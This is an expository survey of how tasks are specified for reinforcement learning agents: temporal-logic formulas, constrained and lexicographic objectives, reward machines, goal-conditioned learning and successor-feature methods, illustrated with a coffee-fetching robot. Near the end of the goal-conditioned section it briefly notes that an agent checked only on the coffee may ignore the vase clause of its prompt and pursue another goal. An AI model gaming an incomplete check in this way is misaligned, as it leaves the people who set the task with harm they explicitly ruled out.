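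The agent aims to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This removes the 34% tolerance for risk, because a faster delivery no longer compensates for a higher chance of breakage. It also removes any reason to hurry, since a delivery after a million steps satisfies the formula just as well as one on step 12. All failures count equally, so the robot with a blocked safe route is still indifferent between breaking the vase and doing nothing.

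A learning algorithm usually still needs a reward. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the common method, which converts the formula into an automaton, forms its product with the environment and constructs a reward for that product. The formula still defines the task, and the reward serves only as the learning signal. Shao considers existing methods of this kind with guarantees impractical because they need too much experience and depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose.

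### Learning a formula from finite experience

For discounted rewards, some algorithms are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any chosen error ε and failure probability δ, such an algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps that the user can calculate in advance. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. This condition holds for "deliver the coffee within 20 steps" but not for "eventually deliver the coffee".

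The argument uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In both, a robot must eventually get out of a room with two buttons. On each press, one button opens the exit with probability p and the other drops the robot into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button opens the exit, and the robot doesn't know which environment it is in. If it keeps pressing the correct button, it is certain to get out eventually, and if it keeps pressing the wrong one, it never will. After N presses, the chance that it has seen anything happen is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give it only about a 1% chance of learning anything. However many presses the user allows, the algorithm fails if p is small enough.

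Discounting avoids the problem by making the choice of button unimportant. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for getting out, the right button has a value of only p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), about 0.00001, so either choice is nearly optimal. A guarantee is easier to give for discounted reward because discounting gives little weight to events that are likely to come late.

An algorithm can do better if it knows something about the environment, such as the smallest non-zero transition probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that guesses this number. Its task is to reach a set of target states, and other researchers had already reduced LTL tasks in general to this one. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ. Eventually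 the guess is no higher than the true value, and the error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user cannot tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

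Palasamudram and colleagues also cite a proof that no general translation of such tasks into discounted reward preserves the best policies. The coffee machine is a small example. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers its tolerance for risk from 34% to about 4%, but how high γ must be depends on the environment.

### Limits, priorities and risk

Other researchers keep numerical rewards but do not add them all together. A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and a cost to limit:

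maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Suppose C is 1 if the robot breaks the vase and d is 0.5. The best policy chooses between the two routes by tossing a coin, which gives an expected return of about 0.396. A robot that may not randomise has to take the safe route, for an expected return of 0.314. Besides requiring randomness, the best fixed policy in a constrained MDP can depend on where the agent starts. Both problems arise because such limits violate the independence axiom.

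Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep independence and drop only continuity, the axiom that some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one. They build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. Without continuity, expected utility still works, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares the lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at a later number only when the earlier ones are equal.

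In place of full continuity, they propose an axiom called Safety First. It designates an unsafe outcome o† so bad that for any safe prospects A and B, and any probability ε above 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)A ≺ B

Even a tiny chance of o† therefore makes a prospect worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome has utility (0, u′) and the unsafe one has (−1, 0), so the first number averages to the probability of safety minus 1. For a step e followed by a safe or unsafe future τ, Shakerinava and colleagues derive

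u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

unless e itself ends the run. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the future is safe, so the reward for e counts only to that extent.

For the coffee robot, the safe route has utility (0, 0.314) and the short one (−1, 0). Under this ordering, the robot will not accept any added risk to the vase for any gain in speed, which no finite penalty could ensure. But the ordering also makes the robot so cautious that it would never fetch coffee if the safe route carried a one-in-a-million risk of a breakage and standing still carried none. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that people really cannot trade off, which may be uncommon.

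They also prove that a lexicographic MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and best from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. The proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted. They leave their own safety number undiscounted because a late disaster is as bad as an early one, so the theorem as stated does not cover their main example.

Risk is different again. Howard and Matheson's risk-sensitive objective of 1972, which Abel and Ho include in a catalogue of goal languages, replaces the expected return with

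−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. With β = 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth about 0.57, so the agent would rather have a certain 0.9, although the gamble's average is 1.

Abel and Ho classify risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. That depends on the discount. If G is an undiscounted sum, the objective ranks policies by the expectation of u = 1 − e^(−βG), and a line of algebra gives

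u(x·h) = (1 − e^(−βr(x))) + e^(−βr(x))u(h)

This is the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with 1 − e^(−βr(x)) as the reward for step x and e^(−βr(x)) as its discount. If no reward is negative, a reward function can therefore express this kind of risk aversion as long as the discount can vary by step. A negative reward would require a discount above 1, which the theorem does not allow.

### Combining tasks with and, or and not

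In 2020 Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman developed the Boolean task algebra, which lets an agent solve logical combinations of tasks without further learning. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, work with these assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions.
- Transitions are deterministic, and there is no discounting.
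- Every task has the same set of possible goal states, and reaching one ends the run.
- Tasks differ only in the final reward for each goal, which is either high or low.

The "or" of two tasks takes the larger of their rewards, and the "and" takes the smaller. The "not" of a task subtracts its reward from the sum of the high and low rewards, which swaps the two. If one task gives the high reward in the kitchen and the mail room, and another gives it in the mail room and the office, their "and" gives it only in the mail room.

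To turn this into behaviour, the agent learns an extended value Q(s, g, a). This is the value of taking action a in state s when the agent aims to finish at goal g, with a large penalty for finishing at any other goal. Ordinary values are not enough because they reflect only the best reachable goal. Applying the same three operations to extended values gives the correct values for the combined task, and the agent then picks the action with the highest value across all goals.

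The original method learned a set of base tasks whose number grew with the logarithm of the number of goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that two value functions are enough, one for the task in which every goal is good and one for the task in which none is. In any other task, the values for each goal match those from one of these two functions. The agent therefore needs only the set of good goals for each task, and "or", "and" and "not" become union, intersection and complement of these sets. With 16 goals, it learns two value functions instead of six and can combine them to solve 65,536 tasks.

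The same result shows how limited this language is. Each task is just a set of acceptable final states, so the language cannot express an order such as "coffee, then the desk". A later system, *Skill Machines*, adds order by using a reward machine to choose a Boolean task for each stage.

Random transitions also make it harder to combine value functions. A lift that takes the robot to one of two coffee machines at random is ideal if either machine will do, but the separate value function for each machine reflects only a 50% chance of reaching it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some environments every non-empty set of goals has a different best action, so no small collection of value functions can cover them all. In their grid of rooms, the combined policies were close to optimal when the agent's moves rarely slipped and further from optimal as slips became more common.

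### Who supplies the labels

All of these languages except the purely numerical ones depend on propositions, and someone has to program how the agent detects them. Krug and Neider (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that reward machines require a new labelling function for every environment and task. For a robot with a camera, recognising that it is holding coffee could be harder to program than the whole reward machine above.

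Krug and Neider's solution is to put conditions on the raw observation directly into the machine, for example "x = 3 and y = 6" instead of "coffee". In their tests, this gave the same results as existing reward machine methods. Such conditions suit coordinates better than camera images, because no simple formula can identify a cup in an image.

The agent can also learn the machine. Parac and colleagues collect sequences of uncertain labels from the agent's runs and record whether each run succeeded. A program then searches for a short set of logical rules that explains as many of the reliable sequences as possible. Whenever a new run seems to contradict the current machine, the program learns another. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, even though some labels were wrong. The method still needs a list of propositions and a detector for each.

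Language models can write a reward machine from a description of the task. *ARM-FM* (2025) does this for tasks such as collecting keys and opening doors, but it takes the labelling function from the environment's source code, which is not available to a robot in a real building. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns to recognise propositions from recorded runs, but people have to label those runs by hand.

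Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, try to automate both parts. A language model writes the propositions and the machine, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, decides which propositions are true in each picture. Because its answers can be wrong, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot picks up coffee on 5% of its steps in u₀, and the vision model reports a pickup in 90% of the images that show one and in 10% of those that don't. After one such report, the probability of u₁ is

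(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so the agent does not yet treat the coffee as fetched. The reward for each step is the resulting change in the expected total reward. The language model also adds physical facts to the machine. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, for example, a mistaken report of an open drawer cannot complete the task on its own.

In a grid world, a robotic manipulation task and a 3D collection task, agents trained with *RM-VLM* succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier methods of getting rewards from a vision-language model. The system still needs some human labels, because the researchers measure how often the vision model is wrong by comparing its answers with the true labels for some of the recorded runs.

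## The view that a task is a goal or an instruction given to the agent

Most reward machines and formulas describe a single task, so a robot trained to bring coffee to one desk has to be retrained to bring it to another. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this by giving the policy a goal, such as "at the window desk with coffee", as an input along with the robot's current state. The same policy then works for every desk.

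Supporters also point out that a robot always ends up somewhere, so it learns from every run how to reach some goal, even when it misses the one it was given. And the designer does not have to write a reward for each task, because the goal determines whether the robot has succeeded.

### Policies and values that take a goal

The policy π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, g), where g is the goal, and the agent learns a separate value Q(s, a, g) for each goal, much like the extended values in the Boolean task algebra. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a condition f_g(s), which equals 1 in states that satisfy it and 0 in all others. A goal can fix the whole state or only part of it, such as the position of a box. The reward is −1 on each step where the condition fails and 0 where it holds, so one formula covers all goals.

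An untrained agent that never reaches its goal learns almost nothing from this reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare such an agent to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The player learns from the miss how to score in a net further to the right, while a standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed.

### Relabelling failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from an attempt that misses its goal, as the hockey player does. Suppose the coffee robot sets out for the window desk and ends up at the printer. The algorithm stores each step of that run twice, once with the window desk as the goal and once with the printer. It recomputes the rewards for the second copy, in which the last step reaches the goal. The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must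 be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

In one test, each action flips one bit in a string of n bits, and the goal is to reach a random target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent is very unlikely to find the target by chance. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

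Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it, though for the third task half of the training episodes had to start with the box already in the gripper. Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target did not work, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

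Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes are random. If a lift takes the robot to one of two floors by chance, the relabelled copy of each run has the floor it reached as its goal, so the lift looks more reliable than it is.

### How a classifier estimates the chance of reaching a goal

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, asked what relabelled Q-learning estimates. When positions are continuous and movements slightly random, the chance of landing exactly on the goal is zero, so the true value of a reward for exact arrival is zero everywhere. Relabelling produces values above zero, but they match neither the expected reward nor the probability density of future states. *C-Learning* therefore proposes estimating this density directly.

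Pick a future moment at random, h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹, and ask where the agent will be. The probability that it will be at g is

p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)[P(sₜ₊₁ = g) + γP(sₜ₊₂ = g) + γ²P(sₜ₊₃ = g) + …]

Methods that treat a task as a vector also use this distribution, under the name "successor measure". At g, it equals the value of a policy that receives a reward of 1 − γ for each step spent there. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the desk on step 8 and stays there scores 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, and one that only passes through on step 8 scores a tenth of that.

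To estimate p⁺, the algorithm trains a classifier on a guessing game. It shows the classifier a state, an action and a second state g. Half of the time g really came later in the same run, at a random moment chosen as above, and half of the time it is a random state from the agent's experience. True futures equal to g turn up in proportion to p⁺(g | s, a), and random states equal to g in proportion to their overall frequency p(g). The best possible estimate that g is a true future is therefore

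C = p⁺(g | s, a) / [p⁺(g | s, a) + p(g)]

and rearranging gives

p⁺(g | s, a) = p(g) × C/(1 − C)

Suppose "at the desk with coffee" makes up 2% of the robot's experience. If the classifier gives 0.9 for a step towards the desk, the odds are 9 to 1 and p⁺ is 18%. If it gives 0.6 for a step away, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and p⁺ is 3%. The 2% is the same for every action, so the robot can ignore it and choose the action with the highest odds.

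Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler algorithm on this result. One neural network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g). Training adjusts both so that their inner product separates true futures from random states. At the optimum,

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log[p⁺(g | s, a)/p(g)]

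and the policy learns to choose actions that make this number large. Relabelling is no longer an addition to some other algorithm, because the true futures are themselves relabelled goals. One approximation remains. The training runs pursued many different goals, so p⁺ describes the agent's average behaviour and not what it would do if it were heading for g. The proof that the method converges requires it to throw away some of the training examples.

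### Networks of up to 1,024 layers

Reinforcement learning researchers usually use networks of two to five layers, because deeper ones have improved results little. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive agents do benefit from more depth. They used ten simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects, or a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid walks to a target, sometimes through a maze. The agents learned without demonstrations or rewards. An agent's score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal.

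| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000× |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios come from tasks on which the small networks almost always failed, and even with the deep network, the humanoid spent only 6% of its time near the goal in the big maze. Performance often improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall in a U-shaped maze.

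The figure of 1,024 layers comes only from that U-shaped maze, where scores were still rising at that depth. It applies to the two networks that compute φ and ψ. The policy network had 512 layers because training broke down with more. A run at full depth took 134 hours, and a run with 4 layers took about 3.

One experiment tested why depth helps by training a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helps an agent both to explore and to learn from what it finds. This fits another result from the same study, that deeper networks brought little or no benefit when contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of previously collected experience.

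Deeper networks also failed to improve the Q-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, with or without relabelling, which suggested that the contrastive objective was responsible. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an objective from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Their network estimates the chance h(t) that the agent reaches the goal at step t, given that it has not reached it before. The chance that it is still on its way after step t is then

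P(T > t) = (1 − h(0))(1 − h(1)) … (1 − h(t))

and the value is −Σγᵗ P(T > t), a discounted penalty of 1 for each step before arrival. Runs that stop before the agent arrives are still informative, because they show that arrival takes longer than that.

With the first version, the humanoid learned to reach its target in every run, but by lunging at full speed and falling over. Its objective counted only the moment of arrival, whereas the contrastive objective counts all the time spent at the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues therefore redefined success as matching a sequence of k goals on consecutive steps. With the same target repeated 32 times, the humanoid slowed down and stayed on its feet.

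With 32 layers, the new method clearly beat 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks, and by a factor of two to eight on long walks with a stable body such as the ant's. In a maze four times the usual size, it succeeded in over 80% of runs, compared with under 30% for the contrastive method. It did worse on the harder pushing task, where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance. The contrastive method is therefore not the only one that gains from depth. Both methods learn by classification, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues think this is probably why depth helps them. The failure of deep Q-learning supports this explanation, but a comparison of two classifiers is not enough to confirm it.

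### Instructions in words

A goal can also be a sentence. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Such models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, which teaches them what to do next but not how close they are to finishing. PRTS learns both. Its contrastive part uses one network to turn the state and action into a vector and another to turn the instruction into a vector, and neither network receives the other's input.

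An instruction such as "put the shoes in the box" is the same at every moment of a demonstration, so the algorithm cannot pick it from a random future step. Instead, it weights each moment by γ raised to the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.995, a moment 100 steps before the end has a weight of about 0.61, and the final moment has a weight of 1. As a result, the inner product of the two vectors comes to measure progress. In one recording of a robot packing shoes, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57 under the correct instruction. Under an instruction that named a soy sauce bottle and a paper cup, it never exceeded 0.20.

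Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy of the model without the contrastive part. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the full model succeeded in 98.4% of trials and the copy in 97.8%. When the scene was familiar but the instruction named a different object, the full model succeeded in 31.5% of trials and the copy in 20.1%. On real robots, the full model followed new combinations of familiar steps in 73.8% of trials, and the best competing model in 35.0%. Learning the link between words and progress evidently helps, although the full model still failed in most simulated trials with new instructions. Unlike the agents of Wang and colleagues, PRTS needs demonstrations, and its training method assumes that every demonstration moves steadily towards its goal.

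Language-model agents take their task from a prompt, which acts as the goal input g, so the same trained model can book a train or repair a program. Relabelling is harder here. For a box on a table, the achieved goal is the box's final position, but when an agent has spent an hour editing files, a person or program has to write a sentence describing what it achieved. Training also usually requires a separate check of whether the agent did what the prompt asked. The designer no longer writes a new policy or formula for each task, but still has to decide what counts as success.

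### What a goal leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a goal specifies where to end up but not how to get there. If the coffee robot's goal is "at the desk with coffee" and it stays there once it arrives, both routes have the same values as under the obvious reward, so it breaks the vase again. Likewise, the humanoid was free to vault the wall because its goal did not require it to go round.

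The designer could add the vase to the goal, making it "at the desk with coffee, and the vase whole". The short route can no longer reach the goal, so the robot takes the safe one. This works because a broken vase stays broken and will still be broken in the final state. The same approach would not stop the robot from rolling through a private meeting, which leaves no trace in the final state. If the designer tries to be safe by specifying the complete final state, she also fixes the position of every chair, and the robot fails whenever somebody moves one.

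Treating the goal as a set of states solves the problem with the chairs, because the set can include every arrangement of them. But the robot will aim for whichever state in the set is easiest to reach, so the designer has to exclude each outcome she would dislike. The experiments above define such sets by reducing each state to a few features, such as the position of a body or a cube. If the features leave out the vase, a goal defined by them can't depend on what happens to it.

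Another remedy is to end the run when the vase breaks. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, show that ordinary contrastive learning makes poor use of this signal. It draws its true futures only from the steps before the failure, and it gives a run that ends after 10 steps as much weight as one that lasts 1,000. An action that reaches the goal just before a crash can therefore look as good as one that reaches it safely. They correct this by estimating the survival mass Z(s, a), the probability that a randomly chosen future moment comes before any failure, and adding log Z to each action's score. With γ = 0.99, Z is about 0.10 for a run that fails after 10 steps and 0.63 for one that fails after 100.

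In twelve simulated tasks, the corrected agents survived longer and spent more time at their goals than the ordinary ones. The average for a humanoid walking to a target rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. But in five of the tasks, the corrected agents reached the goal in fewer runs. Li and colleagues' method requires only a record of whether the run ended in failure, but it does not cover harm that lets the run continue. It also leaves the coffee robot with the same tolerance for risk to the vase as the reward machine did.

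A sequence of goals can describe the route: the coffee machine, then a square on the far side of the corridor, then the desk. The designer now has to plan part of the route, and her plan becomes wrong when somebody moves the vase. She also has new settings to choose, such as the length k, which Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues had to vary across their tasks, using values of 1, 20 and 32.

Sentences are the most flexible option, since "bring the coffee without breaking the vase" states the whole task, but an agent has to learn what the words require. PRTS learns this from demonstrations, so it could learn what "without breaking the vase" means only if some demonstrations showed a robot avoiding fragile things under such an instruction. If an agent is trained with a separate check, that check has to cover the vase too. If the check only tests whether the coffee is on the desk, an agent that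 ignores the second half of the instruction scores as well as one that follows it, and may learn to pursue a different goal from the one in its prompt.

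## The view that a task is a vector applied to learned predictions

The consequences of the coffee robot's two routes don't depend on what the designer values. The short route breaks the vase on step 4 and delivers the coffee on step 8, while the safe route delivers the coffee on step 12. The robot could learn this from experience before anyone gives it a reward. The designer could then state a task by supplying only a task vector, a few numbers that set how much each consequence matters.

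Supporters of this view argue that an ordinary value function mixes facts about the world with the designer's preferences, so the agent must relearn the facts when the preferences change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that makes and sells goods. The production line hardly changes but the prices do, and the agent should not have to relearn the production line when it gets a new price list.

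### Successor features

Barreto and colleagues start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of d numbers that describe the step, w is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the coffee robot, φ could have two entries, one that equals 1 when a step delivers the coffee and one that equals 1 when it breaks the vase. Let φₜ₊₁ be the features of the step that earns the reward Rₜ₊₁. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

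Qπ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ · w + γφₜ₊₂ · w + …] = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + …] · w = ψπ(s, a) · w

The weights move outside the expectation because they are the same on every step. The remaining factor, ψπ(s, a), is the list of successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under π. These totals satisfy a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so any method that learns values can also learn them.

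For the coffee robot, the totals and the resulting values are:

| Route | Delivery | Breakage | Value with w = (1, −0.2) | Value with w = (1, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.478 | 0.729 | 0.332 | 0.260 |
| Safe | 0.314 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The short route scores higher when the weight on breakage is −0.2, and the safe route scores higher when it is −0.3. The robot can therefore change its route without relearning anything. A designer who can't specify the weights w can instead score some sample steps, and the agent finds w by regression.

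### Choosing among learned policies

Successor features describe a particular policy. They tell the agent how well an old policy would do on a new task, but not how well it could do with a different one. Barreto and colleagues therefore store the successor features of several policies π₁, …, πₙ and combine them by generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies:

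π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψπᵢ(s, a) · w

The combined policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, its value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy.

The combined policy can also act in a way that no stored policy does. Suppose the safe route is blocked, the robot knows only the short-route policy, and the weight on breakage is −0.7. Following the short route now returns about −0.032. Setting off two steps later returns 0.81 times as much, or about −0.026, which is slightly better. The robot therefore postpones the trip at every step and never breaks the vase, although it has not learned a policy for leaving the coffee undelivered.

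A second theorem limits the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new task. If the new weights are w and the stored policies are optimal for weights w₁, …, wₙ, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector. The agent should thus do well on tasks close to one it has already solved. The numbers are not very reassuring, however. For the coffee robot with γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 in the weight on breakage allows a loss of 2, which is more than the reward for delivering the coffee.

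In practice the method did much better than this worst case. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up three kinds of objects. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, creating a series of 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others, though the researchers had helped it by including the distance to each of those 8 targets among the features.

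Later work replaced the stored policies with one network that takes the task vector, usually written z, as an input. The network learns ψ(s, a, z), and the policy for z is

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z) · z

The vector now both states the task and selects the policy trained for it.

### Where the features come from

Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula r = φ · w can represent any reward, because a designer can always use the reward itself as a feature. But the agent can only apply weights to features whose totals it has already learned. If the designer later wants the robot to keep out of a private meeting, no weights on delivery and breakage can express that. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) relaxes this limit by proving performance guarantees for some tasks that are not weighted sums of the features.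 It also uses the rewards of earlier tasks as features, so the designer doesn't have to create any others.

The choice of features matters more than their number. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, consider a ring of n states in which the agent can step left or right. With one feature per state, an agent that can be sent anywhere needs n features. But two are enough if they are

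φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

To send the agent to state g, the designer sets w = φ(g). The reward in state s is then cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest at g and falls off on both sides. For a robot on a grid, the coordinates x and y work badly as features by comparison, because every weighted sum of them is highest at an edge of the room. No weights can therefore send the robot to a desk in the middle.

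In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asked which features give the best expected performance on tasks that are not weighted sums of those features. He considered three families of random tasks: reaching a random state, random rewards everywhere, and a few scattered rewards. The same features were best for all three. His proof assumes that the agent must stay close to the behaviour in its training data.

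### Forward–backward representations

An agent can also learn the features and the predictions together. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) begins with the successor measure Mπ(s, a, s⁺), the discounted number of future visits to each state s⁺. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it is the distribution that *C-Learning* estimates with a classifier. If the reward depends only on the state reached, a policy's value for any reward is the sum of Mπ(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺) over all states s⁺. But a full table of M is large, with 746,496 entries per policy for the coffee grid's 432 states and four actions.

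Forward–backward (FB) representations compress this table into two functions, F and B, each of which returns d numbers:

M^π_z(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺), where π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of s⁺ in the recorded experience. F summarises what follows a state and action, and B summarises the ways of reaching a state. A large product of F and B means that the state given to B is easy to reach from the state and action given to F.

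A short calculation shows why this yields policies for rewards that the agent has never seen. The value of π_z for a reward r is

Σ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) B(s⁺)

When z = z_r, F(s, a, z) · z is the true value of π_z for the reward r, and π_z always picks the action with the highest value. A policy that picks the best action according to its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal.

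To train F and B, Touati and colleagues use the fact that the successor measure has a Bellman equation of its own. The expected visits to s⁺ equal the chance of arriving there on the next step plus γ times the expected visits from then on. The algorithm minimises

E[(F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′)]

This formula contains no reward. Here (s, a, s′) is a recorded step, s⁺ is another state drawn at random from the records, and the bars mark slowly updated copies that are treated as fixed. The first term moves the prediction made at s towards γ times the prediction made at s′. The second term raises the prediction for s′, the state the agent reached. This term comes from expanding the square of the full error, which contains the unknown chance of moving from s to s⁺. Averaging over recorded steps removes the need to know that chance.

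FB is closely related to successor features. Touati and colleagues show that if the factorisation is exact, F contains the successor features of φ = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B, a rescaled version of B. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the practical difference is that FB learns the features and their totals at once, while other methods learn them by separate procedures.

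For a single goal g, the designer can set z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier also give a formula for reaching one state while avoiding others, which for the coffee robot becomes

z = B(desk with coffee) − λB(vase's square)

Setting λ means deciding, once again, how much the vase matters. This is harder than before because λ must also correct for how often each of the two states appears in the recorded experience.

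### What the guarantee covers

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says FB can in theory represent any reward, unlike successor features with a preset φ. Touati and Ollivier's theorem covers every bounded reward, but only if F and B reproduce the successor measure exactly for every z. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this requires at least as many features as there are pairs of states and actions. Researchers typically use 50 or 100 features, but the coffee grid would need 1,728, and a robot with continuous positions would need infinitely many.

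With d features, FB has the same guarantee as successor features. If the predictions are exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the d learned features, π_z is optimal for that reward. Touati and colleagues therefore consider FB's advantage smaller than it looks, since both methods produce exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. FB does let the designer increase d without inventing more features.

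For rewards outside this family, z leaves out part of the task. A reward that is uncorrelated with every entry of B gives z = 0, so all actions get the same score. More often, the features blur a reward that changes sharply from one state to the next. A penalty on the vase's square might spread to the squares around it and become too weak to affect the agent's choices. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the error in F · B is at most ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. But Zheng and colleagues show that with too few features, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values that training cannot remove.

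A designer who knows what future rewards will depend on can make better use of the features. In Touati and Ollivier's test on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, B received only the player's position, while F received the whole state. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended on the position, but not one that depended on the ghosts. For the coffee robot, B would have to receive the robot's position and whether it has coffee.

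It is also unclear whether training arrives at the right F and B. The policy π_z depends on F, and F has to predict the results of following π_z, so each changes while the agent learns the other. Zheng and colleagues prove that the standard argument for convergence fails here, though training may still converge. Their alternative learns predictions only for the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. This one-step version did 24% better on average in their tests, but it may not be enough for tasks that need several rounds of improvement.

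### Agents trained without a reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning covers methods that train an agent without rewards so that it has a policy ready for a reward specified later. Researchers often call the resulting agents behavioural foundation models, by analogy with large language models. They usually train these agents on a fixed set of recorded experience, but Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that real-world datasets are often small and lack variety.

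Touati and colleagues tested FB in a maze and on simulated walkers, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, with 13 tasks such as running, jumping and flipping. After training, the agent computed z from 10,000 scored states for each movement task, or from a goal in the maze. On average, it scored 81% as high as agents trained on the same data with the true reward for each task, and 85% with the best dataset.

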